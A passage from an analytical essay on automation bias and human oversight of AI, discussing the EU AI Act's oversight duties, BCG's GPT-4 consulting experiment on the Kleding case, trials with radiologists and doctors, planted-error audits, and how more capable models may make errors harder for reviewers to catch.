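Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the same duty on legal grounds in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They see problems in enforcing a requirement to be aware of the bias, and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour.

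Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. The awareness duty requires only that overseers know they might fail to make such a check.

Courts may also look at what overseers actually do. BCG cites a 2023 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union found that credit decisions people had formally made were effectively automated, because those people routinely relied on an algorithm's score alone.

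### The person using the AI and the later reviewer

The consultants were overseeing an AI they were working with. They had the source files and could question GPT-4 or ignore it. The experiment did not test oversight by a second person, such as a manager, who in many organisations reviews the finished work and may see nothing else.

The coherence scores still give such reviewers reason for caution, since wrong notes written with GPT-4 appear to have scored higher than right notes written without it. But the graders were scoring clarity and persuasiveness, not looking for mistakes. A manager who opened the files or knew the client well might catch many more errors than we would expect from the scores.

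A wrong note on this kind of case can be hard to catch because every statement in it may be true. In the invented example of brands A, B and C, a note recommending A could correctly report that A's sales grew by 12%, and a reviewer who checked the figure against the spreadsheet would find no error. The note is wrong because it leaves out the clearance sale mentioned in the interviews.

Review would also have to be fairly good just to undo the damage. Suppose reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong notes and never spoil a right one. To bring the AI groups' error rate of 34.8% down to the control group's 15.5%, they need:

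34.8% × (1 − *c*) = 15.5%

This gives *c* ≈ 55%, or about 61% for the GPT-plus-overview group. Reviewers who caught half the errors would leave the firm with slightly more wrong notes than if its consultants had worked without AI or review.

### A more favourable reading

About two-thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 recommended the right brand. If BCG had submitted GPT-4's first answer with no human involved, nearly every note would have been wrong, so by that standard human judgment prevented most of the errors.

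Whether the result looks good or bad depends on what people working with AI are compared with. A company that already runs an AI system and is considering adding a human overseer should compare the overseen system with the AI alone, and in the Kleding case people helped a great deal. If a company's staff already do the work well, it should compare their work with and without AI, and in the same case AI made the consultants less accurate.

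The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often consultants caught GPT-4's errors, though. Some consultants did the analysis themselves and may never have asked GPT-4 to pick a brand, in which case they had no wrong answer to catch. Others may have got the right brand from GPT-4 after further prompting.

The consultants' job was to solve a case, not to audit an AI. Someone told to look for errors might be more suspicious and find more of them. But an auditor who hasn't worked through the problem may know the evidence less well, and may become less careful after a long run of correct answers. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

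Some evidence from real workplaces is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a medical chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. Wholesale copying would probably have made the notes easier to tell apart. But similar notes don't show that the doctors would have caught a mistake by the chatbot.

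### Other people and other tasks

The researchers tested one case at one firm, with consultants early in their careers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* notes that more experienced managers might perform differently. The researchers also expect the results to apply best where quality matters more than speed. People paid by output per hour would have even less reason to check the AI's work.

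The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment that gives some idea of how much experience helps. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
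|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice far better than the others, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Senior consultants might likewise do better on the Kleding case but still sometimes be misled.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to expect less automation bias among professionals. Nine of the studies it covers found the bias and four did not, but the evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. The BCG experiment is valuable partly because lack of incentive is a poor explanation for the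 Kleding result.

The result also seems to conflict with a 2024 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 106 experiments. Margondai and colleagues report that it found people and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. The consultants were better than GPT-4 at the Kleding case, yet did worse when they used it. This is probably because most such experiments average over many cases, and an AI that is worse overall can still be right on some that people get wrong. The Kleding experiment had only one case, and GPT-4's first answer was no help on it.

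The experiment may make oversight look easier than it often is, because the consultants could do the task themselves. BCG later gave more than 480 consultants coding tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Expands Worker Capabilities, But Human Oversight Remains Key* reports that those who had never written code reached 84% of a benchmark set by data scientists when they used AI. But someone who cannot write code would have trouble noticing a subtle mistake in it.

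### Later experiments with wrong AI output

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to AI errors they have seen. 577 US adults were shown ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

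The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. People relied less on a tool they had seen fail, but the change was small. Someone who multiplied the observed success rate by the reward would bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. This comparison is rough, because participants' success also depended on their own prompts, which gave them reason to bid less.

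Participants in the diagram study could see which diagrams were wrong, so the study did not test whether people can spot errors. The BCG consultants had no such feedback. A consultant who accepted GPT-4's wrong brand recommendation would have finished the task with no reason to trust the model less next time.

A trial with doctors in Pakistan more closely resembles the Kleding experiment. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

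Doctors who received some flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

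The trial suggests that bad AI advice can still mislead people after a much longer course than BCG's half-hour. But its comparison group received correct AI advice, whereas BCG's control group had no AI. Part of the gap between the trial's two groups could therefore be the benefit of good advice, so the trial does not show that doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

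Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about effort fits Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiters.

### What might help

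One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, reports that earlier research on people found this reduces overreliance. In the Kleding case, consultants would have had to choose a brand from the files before opening GPT-4. Most would probably have started with the right one, as the control group did, and a different answer from GPT-4 would have given them a reason to check again. Some might still have abandoned a correct choice after seeing GPT-4's answer. The firm would also lose much of the time saving, because consultants would do the full analysis first.

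Asking the AI to explain itself is less promising. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. Checking GPT-4's choice of brand meant reading the interviews and redoing the ranking, which was most of the work of solving the case. An explanation would be more useful if it pointed to interview remarks that could change the ranking, rather than adding another paragraph in favour of the recommendation.

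*Confirmation bias* (2025) gives further reason for caution about such aids. It reports two studies that tested ways to help people judge output from an AI they knew to be usually but not always right, and concludes that giving these judges meaningful assistance is "non-trivial".

Schweizer suggests planting known errors in the AI's output and recording how many of them people catch, as do Margondai and colleagues. An organisation could measure its own oversight this way, and the Kleding case was in effect one such test. A useful estimate needs many planted errors. If reviewers catch 8 out of 10, the 95% interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch.

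### What changes with better models

Newer models may well be able to do the Kleding task by now, given how well they do on business-school cases. But more recent research on consulting work suggests that people may fail to pass on the benefits of a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks, with either no AI or one of 13 models. AI raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. The quality of the models' own output rose with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. Merali did not plant errors, so the experiment doesn't measure oversight.

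Overseers can also do harm by rejecting an AI's correct answers. In a 2024 study that Margondai and colleagues describe, doctors using GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. When the AI performs better than its overseer, the overseer has to catch its rare mistakes without rejecting too many correct answers.

Better models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may still be hard to predict. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge made of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer, but someone crossing it still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In the same way, an AI model could improve everywhere and remain just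 as uneven in relative terms. This result depends on the assumptions of a mathematical model, and Gans does not show that real AI systems improve in this pattern.

People may also be less likely to notice errors when they are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. Margondai and colleagues cite studies in which people's attention declined when they monitored systems that rarely failed. Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment, the most direct comparison of better and worse AI tools, supports the idea only modestly.

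People who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help, may also check the wrong things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced software developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Because these shortcuts usually work, it is easy to miss the cases where they fail.

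Errors that are harder to notice don't necessarily cause more harm overall. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and people miss 35% of its errors, so they miss 3.5 errors in every 100 cases. If a better model is wrong in only 1% of cases, people miss at most one error per 100 cases. But if the firm then gives the new model ten times as much work, people could miss up to ten errors where they used to miss 3.5.
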